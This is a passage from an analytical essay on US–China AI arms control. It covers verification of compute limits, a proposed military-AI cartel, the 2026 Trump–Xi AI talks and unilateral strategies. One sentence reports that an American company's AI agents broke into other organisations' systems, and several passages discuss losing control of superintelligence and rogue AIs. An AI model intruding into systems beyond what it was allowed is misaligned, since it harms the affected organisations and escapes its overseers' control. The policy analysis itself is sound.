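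The superpowers cooperated most successfully against third parties. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, because the spread of the bomb would have weakened both. In August 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the report, and pressure from several governments stopped the test, though South Africa went on to build a few bombs. Washington and Beijing might similarly cooperate to keep dangerous AI from terrorists or smaller states, which would make both safer but would not change the race between them.

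### The verification problem

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would have to look deep inside it, which would expose commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. An inspector in a nuclear reactor learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft, but one who examined the country's AI models, training data and plans for using the models could learn a great deal about both.

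Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, the conditions under which verification has worked in the past. This might be true of an isolated government project, but it doesn't describe frontier AI in the United States in 2026, where the same companies use the same kinds of chips to train their best models and to serve customers.

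Rival states could get around the dead zone by limiting every very large training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then not have to tell a weapon from a product. But the limit would also stop companies from building commercial models, so governments and investors would resist it much harder than a ban on weapons.

Coe and Vaynman described a related difficulty in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Monitoring good enough to catch a cheat may also show an enemy where to attack. A list of every large data centre in China would help inspectors, but it would also help the US Air Force choose targets. A Chinese project depends more on secrecy for its protection than an American one does, so Beijing would give up more by opening its sites.

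### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable, rather than have governments try to control AI itself. Members would agree to run military AI on distinct hardware or separate networks, give it a digital watermark, and make its decisions easier to inspect than those of civilian models. They would require the same of any country that wanted their military AI or protection.

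Their best historical example is the rocket. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos so they would survive an attack, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to lift heavier loads. Outsiders could then tell missiles from space launchers, although nobody had made these choices for arms control.

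Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join an agreement for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the treaty against chemical weapons because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in sales. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that a dominant state could set the rules alone, because AI is spreading too widely, and they think even the United States and China together would be too few to do so.

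The cartel would make it easier to see what AI an army is using, which could calm some crises. It would do little about superintelligence, since members could still train whatever they liked. A military could also cheat by running an unmarked civilian model. In a note, Vaynman and Volpe write that such an arrangement could survive cheating if no member can keep a secret advantage for long and cheating gains only a little. They add that being first to AGI must not let a state eliminate its adversaries. If these conditions held, governments would have little reason to fear a rival's project.

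### Checking the chips

Most proposals for verifying a limit on AI training start with chips, because they are physical and only a few factories make them. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would later examine some of the chips, and the developer would have to show that every snapshot came from a training run it had declared. Governments would also track new chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

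Inspectors would need to check only a small fraction of a country's chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 1 percent of them for a banned training run. If inspectors choose 300 at random, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that was used in the run.

This works only for chips on the inspectors' list, and a complete list would be hard to compile. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China differ by enough chips to fill 13 clusters of 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size needs well over 100 megawatts, which is difficult to hide at one site but easier if the chips are split among ten. An agreement would have to begin with a count of existing chips that both governments believed, and every year of smuggling makes that count less reliable.

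*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor chips from outside, and programmes for whistleblowers. Overlapping checks can be strong even if each is weak. If each of the six missed a violation 40 percent of the time and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it only 0.4 percent of the time. But some failures could be related, since a secret data centre could evade several checks at once. Whistleblowers are valuable in such cases because they may know about sites that no device monitors. A defector, for example, revealed the scale of the Soviet germ programme.

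Much of the hardware still needs development and testing, and each government would suspect the other of tampering with it. A limit on compute would also have to keep falling. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Egan reports, then in two years a training run at today's limit would produce a model that would take eight times as much compute today. MIRI's draft treaty tries to address this by setting very low limits and restricting research on better algorithms. It would require monitoring of any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. These rules would make cheating harder but would require far more inspection, and research is much harder to observe than chips.

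Imperfect verification can still be useful. If cheating stays hidden for three months instead of two years, the other side has more time to respond and the cheat has less to gain. How good verification has to be depends on how quickly a secret lead could become decisive, which nobody knows.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump and Xi have met three times this year, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI shortly before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost the same except that the White House writes "super intelligence",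 Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

Some people building AI had been asking for more than this. On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three people who proposed MAIM, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly superior superintelligence.

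Trump refused to slow down. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it needed watching. In the RAND model's terms, the laboratory leaders were warning about c, while the president was thinking about A − B.

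Trump's position softened a little after Shenzhen. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The day before, he had told reporters that minimal safeguards were a good thing and that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

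The most specific result concerns weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA points out that no written statement includes the new understanding. It would also be very hard to verify, because satellite images cannot show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

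The exchange due by November seems to have taken place only as part of the leaders' talks. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. China's account of the talks included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But by 24 November there was no sign of a separate session between officials. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

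None of this limits how either country trains AI, but an incident channel could still be useful. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could convince the other that AI agents found inside sensitive infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. The question is practical, because an American company's agents broke into other organisations' systems in the past year. A call from the right official might prevent a reprisal for an intrusion nobody had ordered, but only if the two sides had already agreed what counts as an incident and who would answer.

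The Cold War offers a hopeful but slow precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't sign the ABM Treaty until 1972, and AI can change a great deal in nine years. Kyle Chan, now at Brookings, thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident the United States is ahead, but Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

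### Choices that need no agreement

A government that cannot stop a peer can form coalitions or negotiate agreements. It can also try to outpace the rival, copy its work, build defences against it or accept its success. These last four choices leave the rival's project running, which the government may be able to tolerate.

The United States is already trying to outpace China, and Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Outpacing requires no attack, and companies pay for much of it. A lead can also give laboratories time to make their systems safer. If Chinese models are seven months behind, American laboratories could spend several months testing a dangerous new system before releasing it and still be first. But if they pause for seven months while China continues, they use up the lead and have no margin left for the next system.

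Katzke and Futerman offer the strongest argument against this choice. A country that races to superintelligence has to avoid a war with its rivals, keep control of what it builds, and then keep its political system intact. If it had an independent 80 percent chance of doing each, it would do all three only about half the time. The argument is weaker if AI brings a gradual advantage rather than a decisive one, but then finishing first is also worth less. Outpacing is unpromising for China in any case while it has so much less compute.

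Copying is a better fit for the country that is behind, because it costs far less than original research. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb closely followed the American design, which spies had supplied, and this probably saved a year or two. With AI, a thief can take the finished product, because a stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. But the thief needs enough chips to run it at scale, and laboratories that expect theft will protect their weights better. Copying also comes too late if the first superintelligence is decisive, or if its owner loses control of it. If a government fears the technology itself, copying would only add a second dangerous system.

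Defences such as secure power grids and hospital networks, stockpiles of protective equipment and quick vaccine production would help against hostile states, terrorist groups and rogue AIs alike. A government can start on defences without knowing how close its rival is to AGI, and most threaten nobody. Missile defence is an exception, because a shield that protects cities from retaliation makes it safer to attack first. The superpowers limited such shields in 1972 for that reason. The main doubt is whether defences can keep up with AI. A country can repair the software flaws that today's AI finds, but it cannot prepare specifically for methods that only a superintelligence would think of. Many of the systems that need protection also belong to private companies, which may not want to pay for it.

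A government could also accept the rival's success, as the United States did with the Soviet bomb in 1949 and the Chinese bomb in 1964. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would still deter a country with AGI, a government could lose the race and keep its independence. It could then buy or imitate the new technology and share in the economic gains. Accepting the rival's success avoids the risk of war over the project and doesn't rule out the other three choices. It does little about the danger of losing control of AI, because an uncontrolled system would not stay in the country that built it. It could also be irreversible, because a government that had waited would have no good way to recover if Fearon turned out to be wrong.

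These choices also affect whether an agreement can last. In the RAND example with c at 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma because the winner gets 100 and the loser only 20. If good defences, reliable nuclear forces and access to the winner's technology raised the loser's payoff to 70, a country would gain only 7.5 by hurrying alone, less than the cost of 10. Careful development would then be stable as long as each country was at least 75 percent sure that the other would also be careful. Outpacing tends to make agreements less stable, because the more a government insists that the winner will dominate, the more reason its rival has to cheat.
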